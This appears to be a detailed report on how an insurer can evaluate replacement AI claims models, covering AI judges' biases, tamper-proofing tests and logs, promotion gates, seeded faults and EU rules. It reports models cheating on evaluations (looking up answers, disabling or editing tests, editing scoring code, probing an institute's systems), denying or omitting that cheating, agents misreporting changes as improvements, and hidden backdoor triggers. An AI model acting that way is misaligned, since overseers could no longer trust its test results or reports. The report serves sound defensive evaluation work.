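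These figures come from inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of a deployed system. For example, they assumed that an in-house team reports 60 per cent of the faults it finds, and that 90 per cent of the faults missed by a model from the same family have a shared cause. With other plausible values for those two inputs, the 5.9 per cent figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and anything that human auditors find themselves.

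The case for using the lowest score is that one weakness can be enough to make a verdict unreliable. A regulator may appoint an auditor who is fully independent of the vendor but runs the vendor's own model on the vendor's own account of events. Averaging the auditor's scores gives 1, which obscures the problem, while the lowest score is 0. Across all 64 combinations of scores in the scoring model, averaging overstated the protection against the worst kind of fault in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for the lowest score.

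However, taking the lowest score counts a 2 for control and a 2 for components as equal protection, which they aren't. In the model, an in-house team with scores of 1, 3 and 3 catches at least 51.6 per cent of each kind of fault. An audit with 2 on every part catches as little as 45.8 per cent but gets the better grade. Multiplying the scores overstates protection even less often than taking the lowest, but understates it more.

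The lowest score is most useful as a warning of which part the insurer should fix first. It is a poor pass mark, because the in-house team with the excellent judge would fail and a weaker arrangement would pass. An evaluator that uses the scheme should publish all three scores.

### A judging plan for the insurer

The insurer can begin by moving some of the AI judge's work to an ordinary program. The program can check whether each explanation cites a real policy clause, gives the correct date and amount, and matches the queue the model chose. It can also look up whether the policy was active instead of relying on the candidate's claim. These checks give the same result every time, and their results don't depend on writing style. But they catch only the errors their author thought to check for, and an author who misunderstands the policy may repeat a mistake the vendor built into the candidate.

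The remaining questions, such as whether the reasons support the decision, should go to a judge from a different model family than both the candidate and the incumbent. A judge related to the incumbent could wrongly protect it. The insurer should also ask both suppliers whether models from the judge's family generated any of their training data. If every available judge has some tie, the laboratory can use two, one related to each side, and have a person review the explanations they disagree on. Even when the judges agree, they may both be making the same error.

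The laboratory should hide the models' identities from an AI judge, as it does from human markers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can bias the verdict in either direction. A third model could also rewrite both explanations in neutral wording to disguise each model's style. However, it might correct or introduce errors, so the insurer would need to check the rewritten versions against the originals.

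A judge comparing two explanations may favour one because of its position. All nine of Kohli's judges tended to favour the first answer, even when told to ignore the order. The laboratory can run every comparison twice with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same explanation wins both times. This doubles the number of judgements, and many split verdicts are a sign that the judge can't reliably tell the explanations apart.

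None of these steps shows how lenient the judge still is. For that, people have to mark a random sample of the same explanations without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names. Suppose they mark 200 from each model:

| | Judge passes | People pass | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Incumbent | 88% | 86% | 2 points |

The error would cancel out if the judge were equally lenient to both models, but here the judge favours the candidate by 6 points, so a candidate that seems 2 points ahead is really 4 points behind. In the earlier example, leniency of only 4 points gave the bad candidate an even chance of passing.

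The estimate is uncertain. If the judge and the people disagree on 12 per cent of the candidate's explanations and 6 per cent of the incumbent's, the standard error of the 6-point difference is about 2.9 points, so the true bias could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to 12 points. Marking 800 explanations from each model would narrow the range to roughly 3 to 9 points but take four times as much human work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction method can reduce the number of reliable labels needed by more than half. An AI judge may therefore save the insurer less human marking than its speed suggests.

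The acceptance rule should specify the judge's exact version, its instructions and the method for correcting its leniency. Otherwise, a vendor whose candidate fails could find good reasons to switch judges, and the rerun would be an uncounted second attempt.

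## Protecting the tests, the scoring code and the records

An AI judge with no tie to either model can apply a fair rule correctly and still pass a bad candidate if someone has altered what it reads or how a program adds up its scores. The judge may have no evidence of the tampering, since all its own steps are correct.

How easily this happens depends on what the candidate can do. A model that only reads a claim and returns a queue has little chance to interfere with its own test. An AI agent that can search the insurer's files and run small programs has far more. The vendor that built it and the staff who operate the test may have opportunities too. Between them, they could affect four things:

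- The tests stop measuring anything if the candidate can find the file of correct queues, or if the vendor trained it on the same 1,000 claims.
- The scoring code could count wrong answers as right after a small change.
- The judge's inputs could leave out the candidate's worst explanations, or include text that the judge mistakes for an instruction.
- The logs could lose a failed attempt, along with any trace of other tampering.

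### What the US Center found in its own transcripts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old test transcripts for cheating. These transcripts record, step by step, what each model did during a test. CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice. The model's intentions don't matter, and a shortcut can count as cheating even if no instruction forbade it.

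In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

| Test | Task | How models cheated | Share of transcripts with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | Looked up answers or walkthroughs online | At least 0.3% |
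| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | Looked up later code that contained the fix | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | Disabled a check to pass the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a particular software flaw | Crashed the server by another route | At least 4.8% |

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains the search. Three AI models read each transcript alongside a list of known tricks and the intended solution, then rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that it showed cheating. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people then confirmed every successful one. The review may have missed some cases, so the rates are minimums. They also shouldn't be used to rank models, because CAISI ran different models on different tests.

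A low overall rate of cheating can hide a large effect on one candidate's score. CAISI found five cases of a model gaming the tests on SWE-bench Verified, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks. Those cases could have raised its score by one percentage point, as much as the insurer's margin for its first claims model. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* points out that loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

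Attempts were much more common than successes. For example, several models tried to edit the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this never worked because the scoring system restored the original files before grading.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI has since changed its own evaluations. Coding tests now run offline, and hacking tests allow internet access only for installing software and visiting approved websites. CAISI also rewrote unclear rules. One had forbidden models to look up any further details of a software flaw, although a human researcher would normally read the source code. The new rule lets models read the source code but not published analyses of the flaw. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms in the transcript review.

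CAISI advises other evaluators to protect the files used in scoring, add checks hidden from the model, and remove anything in the test environment that reveals the answer. But a model may do worse if these restrictions take away tools it would normally have. If the insurer's candidate will use weather records in service, it needs access to them in the test too.

Newer models still try to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least once in hacking exercises with explicit limits. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside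 internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models AISI questioned did not consistently admit trying to cheat, and they described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. They also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts of all the capability evaluations it publishes. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, though its reviewers could only find cheating they could recognise. The insurer's laboratory could similarly read the records of 50 claims that the candidate got right, because any successful cheating would be among the correct results.

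### Promotion gates

Some AI systems propose changes to themselves, and an automated check called a promotion gate accepts or rejects each change without a person deciding each time. For example, the insurer's claims model might rewrite its own instructions every night and put the new version into service if it scored higher. The candidate's builder is then an AI agent that can make hundreds of attempts, so any weakness in the gate matters more than it would in a yearly test.

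Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared three gates for deciding whether to keep an AI agent's changes to a website. The agent edited the site to increase sign-ups, and a simulated group of users supplied the true number of sign-ups. The first gate kept any change that the agent reported as an improvement. The second was a stronger AI model that read the changed files and the agent's summary, with instructions to reject by default. The third was an outside check, on a network the agent could not reach, that accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each gate had three runs of six rounds, and sign-ups started at an average of 33.3.

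| Gate | Accepted changes that did not help | Unhelpful changes accepted | Real improvements accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Separate judge | 44% | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 0% | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, but fewer than half raised sign-ups. When its own reports decided which changes were kept, it made large gains early and then lost some of them to later changes that sounded just as sensible. The separate judge was stricter, but it accepted a smarter-looking page that put users off and rejected changes that would have helped.

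The outside check has a perfect record by definition, because the same number decided which changes to accept and which counted as improvements. Three runs are too few to trust the ranking of the final figures. Park and Choi also departed from their draft plan, which counted an accepted change as a failure only if it had exactly no effect. By that definition, all three gates would have had zero failures, since every unhelpful change they accepted did harm. The new definition is more sensible.

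The judge's errors on the first task seem to come from missing information, not poor reasoning. In a second task, the agent had to build a page with five listed features, which the judge could see for itself. The judge accepted no unhelpful changes, while half of the changes accepted on self-report were still useless. Likewise, an insurer's judge can see whether an explanation cites the right clause, but not whether the customer will appeal.

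An outside measure can also be too narrow. Removing the website's email verification step raised simulated sign-ups, so it would count as progress on an outside check. The judge had rejected that change because the extra sign-ups would be unverified, which might well matter to a real business.

What the gate counts therefore matters as much as where it is placed. The gate in Soni (2026), *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, counts only answers that it can verify and ignores how confident the model claims to be. It requires a strict gain before it accepts a change, and the system that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria. In a trial with a small model, accuracy rose from 20 to 70 per cent on questions the improvement process had not used. The gate rejected one candidate that had only inflated its confidence and another that had become less accurate. On tasks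 the model already did well, the gate accepted no changes.

This was a single run, and Soni acknowledges grading the system's results without outside help. Testing two bad candidates can show that the gate is able to reject a false improvement, but not how often it would miss one.

Making an evaluator impossible to edit does not fix errors already in it. In Wang's robot experiment, only people could change the evaluator. It used a sphere around the base of the arm to test whether the robot could reach an object, and the agent learned to park the robot so that the object was on the sphere's surface. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object was within a millimetre of the surface, yet the robot could not grasp anything at that distance. About two dozen other changes passed when tested on replays of failures that the agent had already seen. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed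 its main task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge.

Bad records also held it back. The system logged some of the agent's requests for new models as failed attempts when nobody had tried them, and the agent then stopped asking. People made 113 repairs to the tests, records and related software, about two for every change the system accepted. This ratio comes from one long run, not a controlled study, so the insurer should not expect to match it. But a gate that spares people from deciding on each candidate may still need a lot of human maintenance.

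A gate's errors can be found by giving it candidates of known quality, provided the candidates are used during the test. *Cortex* (2026) tried this with 29 candidate skills and rules for a coding agent, including placebos, harmful items and four good ones. The results did not support the claim that its gates were well calibrated. The gates rejected the placebos only because the agent never opened them. The agent also left two harmful skills unopened, and the gates tested three harmful rules only on tasks the agent was already failing, where further harm could not show. The insurer would make the same mistake if it tested new instructions only on claims its model already missorted.

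### Why no gate can be perfect

A better gate will make fewer mistakes, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automated gate can avoid them all. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The incumbent and the candidate are computer programs, with no limit on how long they may run.
- The gate is also a program, and it always finishes with a decision to accept or reject.
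- A candidate may run the gate on itself and act on the result.

No gate can accept every candidate that is better than the incumbent and reject all others. Suppose the incumbent gets a certain task wrong, and a candidate performs the same as the incumbent on every other task. On this task, the candidate first works out whether the gate will accept it. If the gate will accept it, the candidate gives the wrong answer, so the gate accepts a system that is no better than the incumbent. If the gate will reject it, the candidate gives the right answer, so the gate rejects a real improvement.

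No gate, even one that makes random choices, can be right at least two-thirds of the time on every possible candidate. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to build a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists.

The theorem still allows for useful gates, because it does not cover how often a gate will wrongly accept ordinary candidates. A gate can also rule out false acceptances if it is allowed to reject some real improvements, for example by accepting only candidates that come with a mathematical proof that they are better. The theorem also does not apply to a gate that uses a person's judgment.

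Limits on time and attempts restore both guarantees, but only for the score that the gate measures. Suppose the gate considers at most twenty candidates and runs each for up to ten seconds. It can then test them all and pick one that scores higher than the incumbent, if there is one. The self-referential candidate fails because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than ten seconds.

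A time limit can also hide a loss of ability. Moser and colleagues describe a system that faces ten tasks and is updated five times. Each update raises the number of tasks it completes in time, from zero to five overall. But the number it would complete without a time limit falls from ten to five, because each update trades slow correct answers for fast ones on fewer tasks. This can happen without anyone gaming the gate. An occasional retest with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

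A promotion gate can have a moving baseline, just as a series of yearly replacements can. The gate in *Regimes* (2026) compares each candidate only with the current version, so after many changes too small to distinguish from noise, the final version may be no better than one from halfway through. Keeping old versions and occasionally retesting them would show whether this had happened.

### Whether the tested system is the deployed one

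Even a correct verdict is of little use if the vendor then delivers a different system. The system that customers deal with includes the model, its instructions, tools, reference documents, supporting software and perhaps a program that edits the model's answers. Tampering or a routine update can change any of these after the test.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) altered one component of an AI system at a time, in six ways, while trying to ensure that the answers the test checked stayed correct. It then compared an identity check, which looks at the components instead of the answers, with several ways of scoring the outputs.

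| Check | Accepted from the original system | Accepted from the altered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based scoring | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Identity check | 100% | 0% |

The strongest judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted the most outputs from altered systems. It also accepted more from the original than rule-based scoring did, so part of the increase is general leniency, but the gap between original and altered systems still narrowed from 9.0 points to 5.6. Most of the acceptances of altered systems' outputs were not marking errors, because the answers were often right, and a correct answer doesn't reveal which system produced it. When Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of an altered system, it flagged 54.0 per cent of the original's outputs and 52.6 per cent of those from a system with altered instructions.

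In another experiment, Su and colleagues tested a hidden instruction that took effect only when a certain trigger appeared. On the ordinary test, the altered system made the same decisions as the original. On 58 questions with the trigger, 81 per cent of its responses were harmful. The rate ranged from 48 to 100 per cent across the three models they tried, all small by current standards.

As with any backdoor, testing more ordinary claims would do little to reveal such a trigger. If it appears in one claim in 100,000, a random test of 1,000 claims has at most a 1 per cent chance of including it.

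The identity check accepted nothing from the altered systems because each alteration changed a component on its list. The check compares fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each component's contents, so changing a component changes its fingerprint. The zero acceptances show that the check works, but only under the demanding condition that the list is complete and has not been falsified.

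### Six protections and what they leave open

The insurer doesn't need every possible protection, and the cheapest ones prevent some of the most obvious tampering. The six below are listed roughly in order of cost.

**Separate permissions** keep the candidate from reading the correct queues, and keep anyone who wants it to pass from changing them. For a model that only sorts claims, setting this up may take an afternoon. Agents that write programs are harder to contain, because the evaluator has to run their code to test it. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) run the code in one place and keep the expected answers and the final verdict in another. They converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each, and the new arrangement agreed with the original graders on 98.7 per cent of attempts. When they had AI agents attack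 it, knowing all the grading code but not the answers, it blocked 75 per cent of attempts. Most of the others succeeded because the original tests were too weak to catch bad solutions, which separate permissions can't fix.

**Hidden tests** use claims that neither the vendor nor the candidate has seen, such as those the insurer closed last month. Someone has to check the correct queue for each claim, and the set becomes less useful each time it is used. The insurer can slow this by announcing only whether a candidate passed. In Park and Choi's trial, an agent that received only that verdict did almost as well as one that also saw the numbers, averaging 110.0 final sign-ups against 113.0. But *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that a system that sees only past promotion decisions can eventually force a false promotion if the gate reuses its benchmark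 and doesn't raise its thresholds fast enough as candidates accumulate. A gate that runs every night therefore needs a regular supply of new claims.

**Read-only scoring code** stops the candidate from changing how the evaluator calculates its score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave AI agents small machine-learning projects in which they could edit the scoring program. The agents tried to cheat in about half of the runs without being told to. That figure combines two agent designs and two small, older models, so it is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere. No attempt succeeded once the researchers calculated the score from a clean copy outside the agents' reach, which added roughly 25 to 31 per cent to the typical running time. Scripted attacks could still use the test data in training every time unless the researchers blocked that separately. Locking the scoring code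 also preserves any error already in it, as it would with Wang's sphere.

**Version fingerprints** let the insurer compare the system in service with the one the laboratory tested. They are easy to calculate, but someone has to list every component and investigate each mismatch. When Su and colleagues changed a setting that was not on the list, the check passed every time, although a third of the outputs changed. A harmless rewording of the instructions made it fail every time, even though no decision changed. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate and perhaps retest, not proof of tampering. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it also supplies the fingerprints, and the insurer has only the vendor's word that they are real.

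**Signed logs with an outside witness** make it hard to rewrite a test's history. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so a later change breaks the chain, and a digital signature shows which key signed the record. In Soni's system, the check identifies exactly which record was altered. But whoever holds the signing key could rewrite the entire log and sign it again. A witness, such as the insurer's external auditor, can guard against this by keeping a copy of the newest fingerprint each evening, which a rewritten log would not match. These records would raise the evidence part of Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence grade from 1 to 2. They do not reveal entries that were false when written or attempts that nobody logged.

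**Attested hardware** is the most expensive option, because the vendor has to run the candidate on suitable machines and agree to do so in the access terms. The processor measures the software it loads and signs a statement of the result, so the insurer no longer depends on the vendor's fingerprints. Su and colleagues cite an audit of commercial AI services that proposed secure hardware because tests of outputs needed many queries and missed subtle substitutions. The insurer still has to trust the hardware's maker, and the statement covers only what the hardware measures. If the vendor trained a hidden trigger into the candidate before the test, the hardware will correctly confirm that the insurer is running the flawed model the laboratory approved.

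## Testing the evaluator and deciding when its verdict expires

Signed logs and fingerprints can show that the laboratory tested the right model and kept its records intact, but not that it marked the answers well. The insurer can check the marking by having the laboratory mark material whose quality the insurer already knows.

### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a known defect placed in the material under evaluation to see whether the evaluator finds it. The insurer could take sound explanations, change the policy clause or the reasoning in some of them, and mix them in with the candidate's. The laboratory's measured miss rate is the share of these faults that it passes.

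Suppose the laboratory finds all 30 seeded faults. If its true miss rate were 9.5 per cent, it would still have a 5 per cent chance (0.905³⁰) of doing so. A perfect result on 30 faults therefore rules out only miss rates above 9.5 per cent, by the usual one-sided 95 per cent standard. If the laboratory finds all n seeded faults, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Seeded faults, none missed | Upper bound on the true miss rate |
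|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 149 | Just under 2% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

One miss among 59 faults raises the bound to 7.8 per cent, and the insurer would then have to test 93 faults in total, with no further misses, to get back under 5 per cent. It should choose the tolerable miss rate before the test, because someone who could test only 30 faults will be tempted to decide afterwards that 10 per cent was acceptable. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate, recommends setting the tolerable rate in advance for any claim about a rate.

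An evaluator that rejects everything will catch every faulty explanation, so the insurer also has to seed explanations it knows to be sound and count how many the laboratory wrongly rejects. Suppose 900 of the candidate's 1,000 explanations are sound. Wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of those would lower the candidate's score by 4.5 percentage points, while missing 5 per cent of the 100 faulty ones would raise it by only half a point. Wrongful rejections can therefore distort the score more than misses, and the insurer may need 299 sound explanations to show that the laboratory wrongly rejects fewer than 1 per cent. If the laboratory is equally strict with the incumbent, most of this error cancels out when the two are compared, but it still affects whether the candidate meets any fixed minimum score the rule sets.

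The arithmetic assumes that seeded faults are as hard to find as real ones, and that each is an independent trial. Thirty explanations with the same wrong date test little more than whether the laboratory checks dates. Mistakes that customers' appeals have exposed make better test cases than hastily invented faults, although they leave out the kinds of mistake that nobody has caught.

If the evaluator recognises the seeded faults, the result is useless. A lenient laboratory could reject every planted explanation and still pass the vendor's bad ones, and an AI judge might detect an edited sentence because its style differs from the text around it. The insurer can make the faults harder to recognise by spreading them over the whole job and making harmless edits to the sound explanations too. Afterwards it can ask the markers which items they thought were planted. Srivastava wants such tests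 run at a realistic workload, but concedes that they are costly and can be gamed.

### Known-bad candidates, blind repeats and back-checks

Seeded faults test the marking, while a known-bad candidate tests the whole process, including the scoring code and the acceptance rule. The insurer can create such a candidate by copying the incumbent's answers to 1,000 claims and replacing 50 right answers with wrong ones. This lowers the score by 5 points, so the candidate should fail if the margin is 3 points. An unaltered copy of the incumbent's answers should pass. Each trial costs about as much as a real evaluation, and a laboratory that rejects a crudely damaged model may still pass one with subtler faults. The insurer should warn the laboratory in the contract that such tests may happen, but not specify when.

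A blind repeat measures the evaluator's consistency by having it mark the same items again under new labels. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports an experiment in which four AI models each decided 50 cases three times. In each of the two model families, the decision varied in only 2 of 100 model-case pairs, but the exact wording of the reasons varied in 40 pairs in one family and 24 in the other. A change in wording therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is unreliable. A consistent judge may still be inaccurate, because one that always favours the candidate will give the same decision every time.

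Back-checks, which worked as part of the package in Gujarat, need no planted material, but the second party should not see the first marks. In the insurer's first example, a candidate that deserved 890 passed with 912, so at least 22 marks were wrong. A random sample of 100 claims would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of those, and would include 2.2 on average. One or two disagreements could easily be honest, so the insurer should agree in advance that any unexplained disagreement triggers a larger sample.

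### Patterns that deserve a second look

Patterns appear only across many qualifications, and a laboratory, an accreditation body or a company that often replaces models will have records of many. Each pattern below could be a sign of capture but also has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates rise with repeat business | Vendors learn the standard and return with better models | Have a second laboratory re-mark samples from new and returning clients |
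| Scores cluster just above the threshold | Vendors stop improving a model once it passes the practice tests | Re-mark the narrow passes; honest ones should mostly hold up |
| One person grants most exceptions | That person is on duty for every urgent replacement | Compare the reasons, and see whether temporary exceptions keep being renewed |
| Later incidents contradict the verdicts | The claims have changed, or a new complaint form brings in more reports | Run the original claims again, then compare incident rates for similar claims |

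Running more checks increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of these four checks had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the checks were unrelated, an honest laboratory would still fail at least one of them 19 per cent of the time. Constant monitoring increases the risk further. When Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried the common practice of testing for a gap between an AI judge's scores and human ones every time a new result arrives, the test raised an alarm in 75 per cent of the trials in which nothing had changed. Li prefers methods that remain valid however often someone checks the results. A suspicious pattern is therefore enough reason to pay for a back-check, but not to accuse anyone.

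### When the AI judge changes

These tests describe the evaluator only as it was on the day it was tested. An AI judge can change suddenly if its developer updates it. Its marks can also become less accurate without an update if the cases change. For example, a judge that learned to mark explanations of storm claims may do badly when the insurer starts selling cyber cover. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement with the intended human standard "judge drift".

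A newer judge is not predictably stricter or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same machine-learning research proposals to old and new versions of three models and found three kinds of change, each of which needs a different response:

- The whole scale can shift. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. An evaluator can correct for this by adjusting the threshold.
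- The order of the items can change, so that some which used to beat others now lose to them. No adjustment to the old scores can restore the order, and the evaluator has to score everything again.
- The scores can stop distinguishing good work from bad. The new Mistral model gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score. An evaluator should not use such a judge for that task.

The Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its defect counts separated good proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's had. Anyone who read only the comments would have approved the model, so a seeded-fault test has to check the final score. The same model could still tell good code from bad, so a judge's record on one task is weak evidence of how well it will judge another.

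Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judgements before a new judge scores anything important. They set its thresholds after seeing much of their data, though the check then gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with judges retrained on newer answers able to replace the old ones with little loss. Those judges had extra training for the same task, which may make them safer replacements than a new release of a general model.

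### When the AI judge disappears

A provider can also withdraw a judge. Across 22 model retirements at three providers counted in Ku and Siddiqui's paper, the median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but neither rule requires the model itself to stay available. The insurer could still read a retired judge's decisions but could no longer test whether it would have passed the same explanation from another model.

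The provider's suggested replacement may decide quite differently from the old model. Groq, a company that hosts AI models, recommended GPT-OSS 120B to users of Llama 3.3 70B. The two models disagreed on 19 of the 50 approve-or-decline cases, or 38 per cent, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. For a second recommended replacement, the models disagreed on 64 per cent of cases, but the old model had approved all but one, so almost any stricter model would have produced a large change. Ku made both comparisons afterwards from existing results, and the newer models had run with different settings, including a higher limit on answer length. The figures are a reason not to assume that two models are equivalent, but they are not an estimate of how often replacements disagree.

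To bridge two judges, the laboratory has to run both on the same cases while it still can. Suppose it chooses 200 explanations of varied quality, has people mark them, and finds that the old judge passes 176 and the new one 160. What matters next is how many verdicts changed:

| | Passed only by the old judge | Passed only by the new judge | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 20 | 4 | 24 |
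| Second case | 40 | 24 | 64 |

The pass rate falls by 8 points in both cases. In the first, the new judge is mostly just stricter, so the insurer could keep its old standard by lowering the required pass rate by 8 points, give or take 5. In the second, the judges disagree about which explanations are good, so the laboratory has to mark both models' explanations again with the new judge. It should never compare the candidate's marks from one judge with the incumbent's marks from another.

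The human marks show which judge to believe. If people passed 158 of the 200, the old judge was the lenient one, and a threshold set to match its standard would be lenient too. The marks also remain usable after the old judge is no longer available. An open-weight judge avoids part of this problem because the laboratory can keep its own copy.

A fixed set of human-marked cases is also useful between replacements. If the deployed model's marks fall, either the model or its judge may have changed. Li has the current judge regularly re-mark the fixed set, because changes in the deployed model can't affect those marks. This method detected an unannounced change of judge in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the system. When alarms for the system and the judge occur at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge, so the insurer would still have to check the system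 once it had a reliable judge again.

### When a change voids the evidence

Earlier evidence may still be valid after the system changes if it does not depend on the part that changed. Srivastava's R-BED includes a register that lists each piece of evidence with its owner, its review date, the exact configuration it came from and the components it depends on. The effect of a change on a piece of evidence then depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on the changed component.

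| How much the evidence relies on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence cannot support any new decision until someone repeats the test, though existing use may continue until a deadline. A major new version of the claims model would void the result of 912 correct claims. A new AI judge would cast doubt on the marks for explanations but would not affect the sorting result, because an ordinary program calculated it.

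Srivastava says that nobody has validated the register or its default values. The register also doesn't cover what to do when many patches accumulate, so each organisation has to set its own limit, such as a full retest after ten patches or a year, whichever comes first. The greater risk of capture is in choosing the column for a change, because a vendor that would have to pay for a retest has an incentive to call its new model a patch. The insurer should decide the size of a change itself, for instance by running a few hundred old claims through the new version and counting how many go to a different queue.

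Evidence also goes out of date when no change has been documented. Srivastava sorts risks into four tiers by how closely they need monitoring. By default, permission to operate lasts at most 90 days in the top tier, 180 days in the second and a year in the other two, and never longer than the evidence behind it remains valid.

### Upgrading in stages

Introducing a new version in stages can help an evaluator catch some faults that a test misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts each new version of a robot's skills through six stages: compatibility checks, isolated tests, a shadow run beside the version in use, controlled activation, monitoring, and a return to the old version if necessary. In a simulation where every upgrade was installed immediately, tasks succeeded 72.9 per cent of the time, but by the sixth round 60 per cent of activations were unsafe.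 With the staged process, tasks succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time and no activations were unsafe. Shadow runs revealed 40 per cent of the regressions that isolated tests had missed.

In a shadow run at the insurer, the candidate would sort live claims while adjusters saw only the incumbent's decisions. This tests the candidate on current claims at no risk to customers, but it doubles the running cost and cannot show how customers would react to the candidate's mistakes. Results from simulated robots are a weak guide to how many faults a shadow run on an insurer's claims would find.

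### The EU's test of substantial modification

European law applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, which must pass a conformity assessment showing that they meet the law's requirements. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the current user keeps the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the definition of a substantial modification as it stood at the end of July 2026. It is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

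*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer one, greatly changing the tool's accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it, so providers can choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment. Because most providers assess themselves, a vendor could list "future model upgrades" in vague terms and later argue that it had planned every replacement. A useful list would give the limits within which the upgraded system must perform.

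The legal texts leave some room for dispute, because the definition covers changes that affect compliance, while the European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, refers to changes that "may affect" it. The Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on the subject when CERRE wrote in June 2026. CERRE wants the guidelines to exempt routine updates, but suggests checking periodically whether many small ones have added up to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series, and such companies would benefit from a lenient reading, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. CERRE also notes that, under the EU's general product rules, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.

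These duties do not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act's rules for listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in products on 2 August 2028. Systems in service before then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, so replacing a model could bring an old system under them. Sorting property claims is not obviously on the high-risk list, which covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. But if the insurer began to use the model's scores to price health policies, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even if the code stayed the same.

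### Who can overturn a verdict

Where no such law applies, nobody can overturn a compromised verdict unless the contract gives them that power. The insurer's audit committee, which hired the laboratory, is the natural choice to hold it. If the committee granted the exception in dispute, the full board or an outside arbitrator should decide instead.

The committee should be able to set a verdict aside but not reverse it. If the laboratory hid that the vendor had paid it, the candidate may still be good, but the insurer no longer knows whether it is. Srivastava's register treats such a claim as unresolved, which does not mean safe. A different laboratory should then apply the original acceptance rule to new claims.

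Both suppliers need a right of appeal, because a captured evaluator can fail a good candidate as well as pass a bad one. The grounds should be narrow, such as a concealed tie, an altered record or a departure from the written rule. If disagreement with the verdict were enough, every appeal would give the vendor another attempt. A deadline of a month is reasonable for most complaints, but not for a concealed tie, which might take a year to discover.

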